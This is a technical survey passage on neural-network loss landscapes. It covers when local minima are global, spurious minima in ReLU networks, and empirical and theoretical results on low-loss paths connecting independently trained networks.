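Kawaguchi proves that, for any depth and widths, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. He assumes that there are no more outputs than inputs, that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, and that YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ has distinct eigenvalues. Baldi and Hornik had proved a case with one hidden layer in 1989 and conjectured the result for deeper networks.

*Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) gives a simpler proof, which assumes only that X and Y have full row rank. The product of the weight matrices is a single matrix R whose rank is at most the smallest layer width. The proof shows that any local minimum of the deep network has the same loss as a local minimum of ‖RX − Y‖² over matrices R of that rank or less, and then that this simpler problem has no spurious minima. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the theorem to every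 differentiable convex loss, provided that the hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input or all at least as wide as the output. The theorem can fail for convex losses that are not differentiable.

Saddles can still delay training. Kawaguchi proves that with one hidden layer, every saddle has a direction of negative curvature, but deeper networks have saddles without one. For example, ½(ab − 1)², the loss of a network with one unit per layer, has such a direction at the origin. Adding a third weight changes the loss to ½(abc − 1)², whose Hessian at the origin is zero. If all weights start at 0.01 and follow continuous-time gradient descent, they reach 0.5 after about 4 units of time in the two-weight network and about 98 in the three-weight network.

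The theorem holds even for a linear network one neuron wide, so it does not depend on overparametrisation. Sun and colleagues note that practitioners find narrow networks hard to train and wide ones easy, a difference the theorem cannot explain.

### Spurious minima in small ReLU networks

Non-linear networks can have spurious minima, and these are easy to construct with ReLU. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) considers networks with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, trained with a loss that is zero for examples the network classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. One can choose the weights so that no neuron is active on half the examples and the network classifies the other half by that margin. The gradient is then zero, although the loss exceeds ½.

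Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, tested whether training runs into spurious minima. They used a "student" network of n ReLU neurons, trained to imitate a "teacher" network with k. Each network adds up its neurons' outputs. The teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and the loss is half the squared error averaged over a normal distribution of inputs rather than a finite training set. If n is at least k, the student can copy the teacher exactly, so the global minimum of the loss is zero.

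Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of sizes. Whenever it stopped at a positive loss, they checked rigorously by computer that a true local minimum lay within a tiny distance of the stopping point. The check required a gradient close enough to zero, Hessian eigenvalues far enough above zero, and a bound on the third derivatives. In the smallest case, k = n = 6, five student neurons roughly copy one teacher neuron each and share part of the sixth, while the last student neuron points away from that sixth teacher neuron.

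| Neurons in the teacher (k) | Neurons in the student (n) | Runs ending near a spurious minimum | Average loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.3% | 0.025 |
| 10 | 10 | 34.6% | 0.022 |
| 20 | 20 | 94% | 0.033 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.1% | 0.018 |
| 19 | 20 | 49.1% | 0.027 |

In Safran and Shamir's experiments, no run ended at a spurious minimum when the network had at least two more neurons than the teacher, though they tried only networks of up to 20 neurons. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves part of this pattern by showing that adding one or two neurons turns several families of symmetric spurious minima into saddles.

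These results refute the strongest version of the conjecture for networks that are just large enough. They count less against the weaker versions, because the loss at the spurious minima is not very high. For a teacher with 20 neurons, always predicting the teacher's average output gives a loss of about 3.4. The average loss at the spurious minima for k = n = 20 is about 1% of that. Whether this counts as near-global depends on the tolerance.

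### Spurious minima at any width

A few extra neurons removed the spurious minima in these experiments, and researchers long believed that enough width always removes them. According to an older theorem, a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons has no spurious minima if it has at least as many neurons as training examples. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) disproved this in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*. They had expected to extend the theorem and had proofs for one and two training examples, but the argument failed for three.

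Their easiest construction to picture applies to activation functions that are linear on some interval, including ReLU. The biases keep every neuron within that interval for every training example, so the network computes a linear function of the input on those examples. If each hidden layer is wider than the input, the weights can make this function the best linear fit to the data. A small change to the parameters leaves the network linear on all the examples, so it can't improve the fit. The loss at such a minimum equals that of linear regression, which can be far above zero. The construction works for almost all datasets in which the number of examples exceeds the input dimension by at least two.

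For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, Ding and colleagues prove that spurious minima exist at any depth and width, as long as the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The theorem has two restrictions. First, the training answers have to be specially chosen for the inputs. Ding and colleagues lift this restriction only for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and a single input, where the result holds for a set of answers with positive volume. Second, the number of examples has to exceed d₀²/2 + 3d₀/2, where d₀ is the number of inputs per example. For digit images of 28 by 28 pixels, that means more than 308,504 examples, and the standard training set has 60,000. Images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels need only 5,151.

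Width therefore does not guarantee that every local minimum is global. But the theorems show only that bad minima exist, not how much of parameter space leads to them.

### Why training may rarely end at a bad minimum

Some bad minima are far from where training starts. A ReLU network can reach its linear-fit minimum only if every neuron is active on every training example, whereas at an ordinary random start most neurons are active on some examples and inactive on others. Frye and colleagues also note that ReLU networks can get stuck when a whole layer outputs zero, and that careful initialisation avoids this.

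Other bad minima do not trap a training run that reaches them. Wide networks can have flat bad minima, but theorems rule out bad basins, which a run could leave only by climbing. The single-neuron example with loss (1 − vφ(w))² and φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8 shows the difference. Its bad minima form the half-line w = 1, v > 0. If a random disturbance moves w to 1.1 while v = 1, the loss rises only from 1 to 1.0025, and gradient descent pulls w back towards 1. As it does so, it also lowers v slightly, at a rate of about (w − 1)²/4.

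Disturbing w in either direction lowers v, so repeated disturbances move the network along the half-line towards v = 0. Once v is negative, gradient descent pushes w away from 1 and the loss falls to zero. Without noise, gradient descent would stay on the half-line forever. Escape is slow even with noise. If disturbances keep w about 0.1 away from 1, v takes about 400 units of time to fall from 1 to 0, or 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

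Proofs exist that gradient descent from a random start reaches a global minimum in extremely wide networks. Ding and colleagues report that the proofs available in 2019 required the number of neurons to grow at least as the sixth power of the number of training examples. For 50,000 images, that is about 10²⁸ neurons, ignoring constants. In those proofs, the parameters also stay so close to their starting values that the network behaves almost like a linear model. Ding and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that practical training is different.

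Similar final losses are weak evidence about minima if training has not reached a minimum. Dauphin and colleagues trained a network with seven hidden layers to reconstruct images of digits, and SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. When they continued from that point with a method designed to escape saddles, the error fell to 0.57. Several SGD runs that stalled at the same error could easily be mistaken for evidence that minima have similar loss.

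The same caution applies to language models, because the Hessian of a trained model can have many negative eigenvalues. The lowest possible loss for these models is also unknown, so researchers can repeat training to check whether the final losses agree, but they can't tell from this whether those losses are close to the global minimum.

### Equal training fit, unequal test accuracy

Minima with the same training loss can perform differently on new data. In the digit experiment by Choromanska and colleagues, the correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500. They concluded that searching for the lowest possible training loss is of limited use.

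Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced networks that fit their training data perfectly but did badly on test data. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels and gave every copy a random label. After training a network to fit these labels, they started ordinary training on the correct labels from its weights. For the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, plain SGD reached 100% training accuracy from both this initialisation and a random one. Test accuracy was 84.8% from the random initialisation and 56.0% from the one trained on random labels.

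Liu and colleagues call these endpoints global minima because they classify every training image correctly. The cross-entropy loss could still fall slightly, but such small differences in training loss can't explain the 29-percentage-point gap in test accuracy. From the prepared start, plain SGD moved only about 0.2 times the length of the final parameter vector, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. It apparently found a nearby solution that fitted the correct labels and kept much of the structure learned from the random labels.

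Common training techniques recover most of the lost test accuracy. With randomly cropped and flipped images, test accuracy from the prepared start rose to 89.4%, compared with 93.4% from a random start. Adding weight decay raised these to 94.2% and 94.7%. Both techniques change the training loss, so two solutions that fitted the original data equally well may no longer have equal loss. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, does not change the loss surface, but on its own it raised test accuracy from the prepared start to 89.0%, almost the same as the 89.2% from a random start.

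## Finding curved low-loss paths between trained networks

A low-loss path between two networks shows that they share a low-loss region, which equal training loss alone does not. The straight line between independently trained networks usually passes through high loss, so researchers must search for a curved path in a space with millions of dimensions. Freeman and Bruna searched for such paths in 2016 using chains of straight segments, but according to Garipov and colleagues, this method had difficulty reaching even 80% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two methods from 2018 performed much better.

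### Training the bend of a curve

Garipov and colleagues fix the endpoints w₁ and w₂ and give the path one adjustable point θ, the bend, which has as many coordinates as the network has weights. In the simpler version, the path runs straight from w₁ to θ and then straight on to w₂. The other version is a quadratic Bezier curve,

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂,

which bends towards θ without passing through it. The aim is to minimise the average of L(φ(t)) over t between 0 and 1. The bend starts at the midpoint of the straight line, and each training step works as follows:

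1. Draw t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the weights φ(t) and the gradient of the loss there, on a small batch.
3. Multiply this gradient by the coefficient of θ, which is 2t(1 − t) for the Bezier curve, and move θ against the result.

An epoch of training the path usually takes less than 50% longer than an epoch of ordinary training. Networks with batch normalisation also need an extra pass over the data at every point tested on the finished path, to compute the means and variances for that point.

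In the network with two hidden units, the straight line between the endpoints a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (−1, 0) has a barrier of ½. If we replace the line with a quadratic Bezier curve with its bend at a = b = (0, h), the output at t is (1 − 2t)² + 4h²t²(1 − t)², and the average loss is lowest when h² = 4.5. The highest loss on the curve is then about 0.025, a twentieth of the straight-line barrier. A half circle joins these endpoints at zero loss, but a quadratic curve can't match a circle exactly. The method also minimises the average loss instead of the peak. Setting h² to 4.83 would lower the peak to 0.021.

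The table gives the highest test error, in per cent, that Garipov and colleagues measured at the endpoints and at 121 evenly spaced values of t on each path.

| Network and dataset | Endpoints | Straight line | Bezier curve | One-bend chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
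| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the training loss (including the weight-decay penalty) peaked at 2.57 on the straight line and at 0.04 on the Bezier curve, the same as at the endpoints. The one-bend chain between the Wide ResNets is the exception in the table, as its test error more than doubled at the worst point, although its training error was zero at every point measured. The method also worked on a recurrent network that predicts the next word. Its test perplexity, a measure of uncertainty for which lower is better, was about 79 at the endpoints. It peaked at 616 on the straight line and at 84 on the curve.

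The paths are not unique. Two chains trained between the same VGG-16 endpoints with different random seeds ended with bends 29.6 apart, although both bends started at the same midpoint. The endpoints were 50 apart.

Constant accuracy along a path is much weaker evidence than constant loss. In a ReLU network with n layers and no batch normalisation, multiplying all weights by a positive t and the biases of layer i by tⁱ multiplies every logit by tⁿ, so the predicted classes stay the same. Two networks can therefore be joined by shrinking one to the origin and growing the other from there, and each keeps its accuracy everywhere except at the origin. But the loss rises to about 2.3 for ten classes, which is how Garipov and colleagues distinguish such trivial paths from the ones they found.

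### The nudged elastic band

Draxler and colleagues look for the path whose highest loss is as low as possible, which chemists call the minimum energy path. The space is too large to find this path exactly, so they approximate it with the nudged elastic band, a method from molecular physics.

The method represents the path by a chain of points, called pivots, initially spaced evenly along the straight line. If every pivot simply followed the gradient downhill, the pivots would slide off the ridge towards the endpoints and leave a gap where the loss is highest. Springs between neighbouring pivots prevent this, but strong springs pull the chain straight and make it cut corners. The "nudge" solves both problems by letting the loss act only perpendicular to the path and the springs only along it. If τ is the unit vector along the path at pivot p, the loss pushes the pivot in the direction

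−[∇L(p) − (∇L(p)·τ)τ].

Draxler and colleagues found no spring strength that worked for all networks, so they dropped the springs and spaced the pivots out again at every step. They used an automated version, AutoNEB, to add pivots where the chain was too coarse. After each round of training, they measured the loss at nine points between neighbouring pivots and inserted a new pivot where it exceeded a straight-line estimate by at least 20% of the range of losses along the chain. A full search took 14 rounds, with the learning rate falling from 0.1 to 0.001.

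On the one-unit network, the chain from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) never moves, because the gradient along that line has no component perpendicular to it. The method returns a peak loss of ½, which is correct. If we add a second unit that is switched off at both endpoints, the chain still doesn't move, because the gradient in the new unit's weights is zero as long as both are zero. The method again returns ½, which is now wrong because a path of zero loss exists. A tiny random disturbance would start the chain moving towards that path. Garipov's method has the same weakness here, because it also starts from the midpoint of the straight line.

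### From single paths to ten networks

A chain can also settle on a poor path, and Draxler and colleagues deal with this by joining paths end to end. If the path from A to B peaks at a loss of 0.002 and the path from B to C peaks at 0.003, joining them gives a path from A to C that peaks at 0.003. Nine paths that link ten networks into a tree therefore give an upper bound on the barrier for all 45 pairs.

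They trained ten networks per architecture and first connected one of them to the other nine. Removing the link with the highest peak loss splits the networks into two groups, so they searched for another path between the groups and kept it if its peak loss was lower. They repeated this until they had tried every pair or the computing budget ran out. The ten networks were not symmetric copies of one another. For the ResNets and DenseNets, the sets of test images that any two networks misclassified overlapped by at most 70%.

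The table gives the average training loss at the endpoints, the average peak over the links of the final tree, and the difference.

| Network | CIFAR-10: ends | Peak | Rise | CIFAR-100: ends | Peak | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 convolutional layer, width 12 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.095 | 1.617 | 1.903 | 0.286 |
| 1 convolutional layer, width 96 | 0.332 | 0.390 | 0.058 | 1.055 | 1.330 | 0.276 |
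| 3 convolutional layers, width 48 | 0.092 | 0.116 | 0.025 | 0.439 | 0.612 | 0.173 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.205 | 0.209 | 0.004 | 1.089 | 1.155 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.353 | 0.544 | 0.191 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0022 | 0.0141 | 0.012 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 0.255 |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.002 | 0.0050 | 0.0223 | 0.017 |

DenseNet-100 on CIFAR-10 is the best case. Its training loss rises about fivefold along the path, but only from 0.0005 to 0.0026, and test error rises from 4.9% to 5.1%. During ordinary training, the loss of these networks doesn't fall below 0.0026 until epoch 205 of 266. The barrier is larger for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, where training loss rises from 0.043 to 0.298, a level that the networks pass at epoch 71 of 136 during training. That is still far below the loss of 4.6 at initialisation, and test error rises only from 30.3% to 32.4%.

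Draxler and colleagues conclude that the saddles get lower as networks become wider and deeper, until they essentially disappear. The peak loss does mostly fall, but so does the loss at the endpoints, and the rise from endpoint to peak changes less regularly. Widening the one-layer network eightfold cut the rise by 40% on CIFAR-10 but only 4% on CIFAR-100. ResNet-8 has a smaller rise than the deeper ResNet-56 on both datasets. The clearest pattern is that the rise is larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 for every architecture they tested.

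Since each peak is only an upper bound, a larger rise could also mean that a low path was harder to find. Two other experiments support the effect of width more directly. Draxler and colleagues cite Ballard and colleagues, who used the same kind of chain on a network with three hidden neurons and found high barriers that disappeared when they added more neurons. Garipov and colleagues varied the width of the fully connected layers in a CIFAR classifier from 300 to 1,000 neurons. As the layers widened, the gap between the worst loss on the curve and the loss at the endpoints shrank, and the curve became shorter relative to the straight line between the endpoints.

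### Endpoints trained in different ways

In both 2018 experiments, the two endpoints differed only in their random starts and training randomness. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, asked whether the training recipe matters. They trained a reference VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and six variants, each with one change:

- batches of 4,000 images instead of 100
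- the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of SGD
- a learning rate that falls linearly instead of in steps
- weight decay a hundred times weaker
- a wider spread of initial weights
- no data augmentation

Garipov's one-bend chains connected the reference network to all six variants. Within a few epochs of training each chain, validation accuracy along it was close to that of its endpoints. Joining the chains at the reference network connects all 21 pairs of networks. Researchers had expected some of these pairs to be isolated from each other, particularly the large-batch and small-batch networks, because large batches tend to lead to sharper minima. However, the evidence for the six chains is validation accuracy, which is the weaker measure.

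### Wedges and simplexes

These results suggest a region that is large in many directions, rather than a network of thin tunnels. *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Fort and Jastrzebski, 2019) proposes a simple model of such a region. In a space of D dimensions, a point has low loss if all but n of its coordinates are close to zero, where n is only slightly smaller than D. The low-loss set is then a union of thin n-dimensional slabs, called wedges, and the loss at any point is its distance to the nearest wedge.

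With D = 3 and n = 2, the wedges are the three coordinate planes, and the loss is the smallest absolute value among the three coordinates. The points (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both have zero loss. At the midpoint of the straight line between them, (½, 1, ½), the loss is ½. But a path with one bend, at (0, 1, 0), stays on the planes, where the loss is zero. The model reproduces the main finding of 2018, that a path with a single bend can connect two trained networks at low loss when the straight line between them does not. It also reproduces the results on training in random subspaces. In the model, this training succeeds once the subspace has more than D − n dimensions.

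To compare the wedge model with trained networks, Fort and Jastrzebski used an even simpler way to find paths. They divided the straight line between two networks into segments, placed a hyperplane perpendicular to the line at each division, minimised the loss within each hyperplane and joined the resulting points. In a small convolutional network, the path deviated from the straight line in roughly the same direction throughout the first half. The deviations in the second half also shared a direction, but it was almost perpendicular to that of the first half. This is consistent with a path that crosses from one wedge to another. They extended the method to several networks at once and report low-loss surfaces that connect up to ten.

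The model is not evidence that low-loss regions are connected, because its wedges are connected by construction. They all contain the origin, where the model's loss is zero, whereas a real network with all its weights at zero gives the same output for every input.

Benton and colleagues measured how far such regions extend by fitting simplexes to them. A simplex generalises a triangle to any number of dimensions and contains every weighted average of its corners. They used trained networks as some of the corners and trained the remaining corners, called connectors, one at a time. Each connector was trained to minimise the average loss at five random points in the structure, minus a small multiple of the logarithm of the structure's volume. The volume term favours large simplexes, because the loss alone would not stop the connectors from crowding together.

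In one experiment, they joined seven VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 through nine connectors, forming 12 linked simplexes. In another, they joined only two networks and kept adding connectors. The volume of the resulting structure stayed large up to ten connectors, but adding an eleventh reduced it to about 10⁻⁴, from a maximum of about 10⁵. They sampled 25 networks from each of these structures, and all had more than 98% training accuracy. They conclude that the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions.

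The low-loss region has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, far more than ten. The loss is continuous, so if the threshold is slightly above a network's loss, a small ball around that network lies entirely inside the region. The experiment shows that the region also extends a long way in ten directions at once, and every weighted average of the corners appears to be a good network too. It is unknown how many more such directions exist, because the collapse at eleven may reflect a limit of the search or of flat-sided shapes.

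### Moving one layer at a time

Most of these experiments used image classifiers of a few closely related types. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected*, developed a method that works on a wider range. It doesn't bend a complete path. Instead, it walks from one network to the other in thousands of small steps:

1. Move the weights of some layers slightly towards the destination, for instance by 0.1% of the remaining distance.
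2. Rescale each layer so that its weights have the same variance as at the start.
3. Train the network briefly until its loss falls below a threshold, such as 0.04.
4. Rescale again, record the point and repeat.

The rescaling is necessary because the average of two unrelated weight vectors is shorter than either. If they have equal length and are perpendicular, their average has half the variance of either one. The order in which the layers are moved matters even more. The usual scheme starts with the layers nearest the input and adds later ones in stages. When Tian and colleagues moved all layers of a ResNet18 at once, the walk stalled at a barrier. Leaving out the rescaling raised the peak loss from 0.04 to about 0.2, and leaving out the training raised it above 4.

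They connected independently trained networks of about ten types, including a compact transformer that classifies images. For their three main architectures on CIFAR-10, they tested at least ten pairs each, and the training loss stayed below 0.1. With more tuning and computation, they kept one ResNet18 path below 0.006. A companion procedure moves a network towards the origin at low loss, which makes it possible to connect networks whose weights differ in size because of different weight decay. They also connected two networks in sharper minima, both trained with a constant high learning rate and no weight decay.

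Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, adapted the method to a diffusion model that generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, a small contrastive model trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. They replaced SGD with Adam in the training step and changed the order in which layers start moving. In the diffusion model, the order runs from the outermost layers inwards, and layers that handle the same image resolution on the way in and on the way out start at nearly the same time. In NanoCLIP, the order alternates between the image and text parts.

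| Model | Peak training loss, AutoNEB | Peak training loss, layer-wise | Time for the layer-wise path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.17 | 0.03 | 59 hours |
| NanoCLIP | 6.69 | 0.09 | 77 hours |

Yao and colleagues tested one pair of networks for each model. They describe their result as the first outside classification, but a few months earlier Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard had connected small networks that solve a differential equation. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard used a Bezier curve and penalised the squared difference between the loss on the curve and the loss at an endpoint. For both forms of the loss they studied, the straight line between the networks crossed a high barrier, while the loss along the curve was flat. None of these experiments includes a large language model.

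A layer-wise walk produces separate points and approaches its destination without reaching it. Tian and colleagues therefore measured the loss at 50 places between consecutive points on a transformer path and found that it stayed low. In the diffusion model, Yao and colleagues tested the straight line from a late point on the walk to the destination. The loss peaked at 0.038 on this line, compared with 0.034 on the walk up to that point, so crossing the remaining gap raises the barrier only slightly.

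### Attempts to repeat the 2018 results

Tian and colleagues also reran both older methods and got much worse results than those in the original papers. In four AutoNEB runs on ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10, the training loss peaked at 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65. Draxler and colleagues reported an average peak of 0.032 for the same architecture and dataset. They discarded bad paths when building their tree, which may explain part of the difference, but even the lowest of the four peaks is 16 times their average. Batch normalisation is another possible cause, since its statistics have to be right at every point on the path, but the disagreement remains unexplained.

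The code that Garipov and colleagues released has a different problem. Its training script uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights unless the user changes the seed. The resulting networks are related, which makes them much easier to connect. Tian and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks this way and found that the weights of corresponding layers had cosine similarities between 0.45 and 0.98. With different seeds, the similarities were close to zero.

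This doesn't show that the published endpoints were related. The released script uses PyTorch, while the original paper reports that its curve-finding experiments ran in TensorFlow, from different random initialisations. More troubling, when Tian and colleagues used the released code to connect two independent VGG-16 networks, the training loss peaked above 1.15, compared with a published peak of about 0.04 for this architecture. But this was a single attempt, and a failed search doesn't prove that there is a barrier. In another test, AutoNEB failed to connect two compact transformers that the layer-wise method then connected with a peak loss of 0.3.

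### What a path can establish

A low-loss path between two networks is valid evidence that they share a low-loss region, however much effort it took to find. But the networks along the path are products of further training. The lowest training loss on Garipov's VGG-16 curve was 0.028, compared with 0.04 at its ends, so some networks on the curve fit the training data better than the two it connects. Tian and colleagues estimate that the layer-wise search for a ResNet18 path takes at least 3,584 passes over the data, while each endpoint took 30. We can therefore learn little from such a path about how common low-loss points are between two networks, or whether ordinary training would ever follow it.

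A path also shows that two networks are connected only for loss thresholds at or above its peak. The DenseNet-100 paths, whose peaks average 0.0026, do not show whether the networks are connected at a threshold of 0.001. For classifiers trained with plain cross-entropy, we can sometimes lower the peak. Suppose that every network on a path classifies all training examples correctly. Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by a large enough number then makes the loss as small as we like along the whole path. We can scale up the first network, follow the scaled path and scale back down at the other end, and the loss never exceeds that of the endpoints. The Wide ResNet chain with zero training error appears to meet this condition, at least at the points measured, despite its poor test error. The argument fails if the loss includes weight decay, because scaling up the weights increases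 the penalty.

Inferring one connected region from connected samples is harder to justify. If 26% of training runs ended in some other region, ten runs would still all end in the main region about 5% of the time, so a tree over ten networks can't rule this out with much confidence. Ten pairs with no network in common are somewhat stronger evidence, as they would all be connected about 5% of the time if 15% of runs ended in a second region. A single pair is weak evidence, because two random networks would lie in the same region half of the time even if there were two equally common regions.

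All of these figures are for ordinarily trained networks. In these experiments, nobody tried to connect the networks that Liu and colleagues trained from a random-label start or the spurious minima that theorists have constructed.

Draxler and colleagues conjecture in their introduction that low-loss solutions form a single connected region, but they state this as a finding in their conclusion. Tian and colleagues instead made their claim more cautious. They described the low-loss space as fully connected in the 2025 title of their paper, then retitled it *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* when it appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2026. In the discussion of that version, they call the single region a plausible hypothesis that no theory yet supports for such networks.

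## Theorems on when the minima form one connected set

Several theorems guarantee low-loss paths between networks, but each requires either far more neurons than practical networks have or solutions with a special property. Most of the proofs build these paths from the same two moves, which a network with three hidden neurons can illustrate.

### A spare neuron in the XOR network

The XOR of two binary inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU neurons without biases can compute it:

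max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Draxler and colleagues use XOR to illustrate why spare capacity matters. In their example, hidden neuron A is active only on the input (1, 0), and hidden neuron B only on (0, 1). Exchanging the two neurons' weights gives another network with the same outputs. With only two hidden neurons, every path between the two networks passes through high loss.

In this bias-free version we can calculate how high the loss must rise. A's weight on x₁ has to go from 1 to −1, so it must pass through 0. At that point A outputs nothing on (1, 0) and the same amount on (0, 1) as on (1, 1). Only B can then produce the correct answer on (1, 0), and for that it needs a positive weight on x₁, which makes its output on (1, 1) at least as high as on (0, 1). The whole network therefore outputs at least as much on (1, 1), where the correct answer is 0, as on (0, 1), where it is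 1. Whether the network makes this error or gets (1, 0) wrong instead, its mean squared error over the four inputs is at least 1/8.

Now add a neuron C whose outgoing weight is zero. The exchange takes six steps:

1. Give C the incoming weights of B.
2. Shift B's outgoing weight gradually to C, keeping the sum of the two at 1.
3. Give B, which no longer affects the output, the incoming weights of A.
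4. Shift A's outgoing weight to B.
5. Give A the incoming weights of C.
6. Shift C's outgoing weight to A.

None of these steps changes the output, because steps 1, 3 and 5 change the incoming weights of a neuron with zero outgoing weight, and steps 2, 4 and 6 shift outgoing weight between two identical neurons. Repeating the exchange can put the neurons in a layer of any size in any order. Draxler and colleagues note that a second layer of two neurons also makes a zero-loss path possible, so extra depth can replace extra width here.

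According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* by Şimşek and colleagues shows that one spare neuron per layer is enough to connect all the reordered copies of a global minimum in deeper networks.

Without the extra neurons, the reordered copies of a minimum can be disconnected from each other. Freeman and Bruna consider a ReLU network trained on outputs that the same network produced, with inputs that cover the whole space. Each neuron switches on and off along a boundary in the input space. Any path to a reordered copy has to move these boundaries, and moving them raises the loss above zero.

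Independently trained networks usually differ by more than the order of their neurons, so a path between them must also change the function the network computes.

### Merging nearly parallel neurons

Even if a trained network has no silent neurons, some neurons in a very wide layer must have nearly parallel incoming weights. Freeman and Bruna show that two such neurons behave almost like one, so merging them changes the loss only slightly and frees a neuron.

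The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. If two such networks have loss at most c, a path joins them on which the loss never exceeds the larger of c and ε. The size of ε depends on the lowest loss that a small number of neurons can achieve, the increase in loss from giving up that many neurons, and the angle through which the remaining neurons have to turn. Giving up more neurons lowers the first quantity but raises the other two. With n inputs, the resulting bound on ε shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/n).

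This rate is extremely slow when there are many inputs. Halving the bound takes 4 times as many neurons with 2 inputs, but about 10⁹²⁵ times as many with the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem also concerns the expected loss over the data distribution rather than the training loss, and Freeman and Bruna say that extending the asymptotic result to a finite training set requires care. The theorem also assumes a limit on the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector and a penalty on the absolute values of the outgoing weights.

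### Twice as many neurons as training examples

For a training set of N examples, enough width removes the gap entirely. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves that the sublevel set is connected at every threshold if the first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons and each later layer is narrower than the one before. The theorem holds for any convex loss, including cross-entropy, which has no finite minimum. The training inputs must all be different, and the activation must be similar to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero.

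The proof first makes the first hidden layers of the two networks equal. If N neurons have linearly independent outputs on the N examples, they can supply any values that the next layer needs. The remaining N neurons can therefore become silent, take on the incoming weights of the other network and then take over. The rest of the path works as follows:

1. Adjust the later weight matrices, at constant loss, until each has the highest possible rank.
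2. Change the later layers of one network gradually into those of the other, except for the second layer of weights. Keep adjusting that layer so that the outputs on the training examples stay the same.
3. The two networks now differ only in the second layer of weights. Move the outputs of both in straight lines towards a common set of outputs with lower loss. Since the loss is convex in the outputs, it does not rise on either line.

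Step 2 works backwards from the outputs to the weights, which is possible because leaky ReLU is invertible and the layers get narrower. The narrowing is also needed for the weight matrices to change continuously without losing rank. Rectangular matrices of full rank form a connected set, but invertible square matrices do not, because their determinant can't change sign without passing through zero. For ordinary ReLU, which is not invertible, Nguyen requires every hidden layer to have at least 2N neurons.

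A width of N gives a weaker guarantee. If one hidden layer has at least N neurons and the later layers get narrower, there are no bad valleys, meaning that the loss can get arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value within every component of every sublevel set. There may still be several separate valleys that all reach the bottom, like the two branches of ab = 1. After a question from Peter Bartlett, Nguyen studied widths between N and 2N in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021). According to Zhao and colleagues, this work reduced the width required for connectedness to N + 1.

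These theorems still allow flat spurious minima, but they guarantee a path from each one to lower loss along which the loss never rises. Nguyen also warns that gradient descent can fail on a connected surface because of saddles or a bad starting point.

### Networks that can lose half their neurons

For CIFAR-10, 2N is 100,000 neurons. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, avoid such widths by connecting only some solutions. Experiments had found paths only between trained networks, so they looked for a property of trained networks that would imply such paths.

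The property is called dropout stability, after dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step. A network is ε-dropout stable if at least half the neurons in each hidden layer can be removed without raising the loss by more than ε. The remaining neurons' outputs may all be multiplied by one constant after the removal. The same must hold when neurons are removed from only the last few hidden layers. One suitable choice of neurons is enough, so it need not be random.

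Any two ε-dropout-stable ReLU networks, A and B, are then connected by a path on which the loss exceeds the higher of their two losses by at most ε. With one hidden layer, the path is easy to describe:

1. Move A's outgoing weights in a straight line to those of its halved version. The loss is convex in the outgoing weights, so it rises by at most ε.
2. Give A's silent neurons the incoming weights of the neurons that survive in the halved version of B.
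3. Move the outgoing weights in a straight line from A's surviving neurons to the copies of B's. Both halved networks have low loss, so by convexity every mixture of them does too.
4. Use the neurons that have now become silent to put everything in B's order, as in the XOR network.
5. Follow step 1 in reverse for B.

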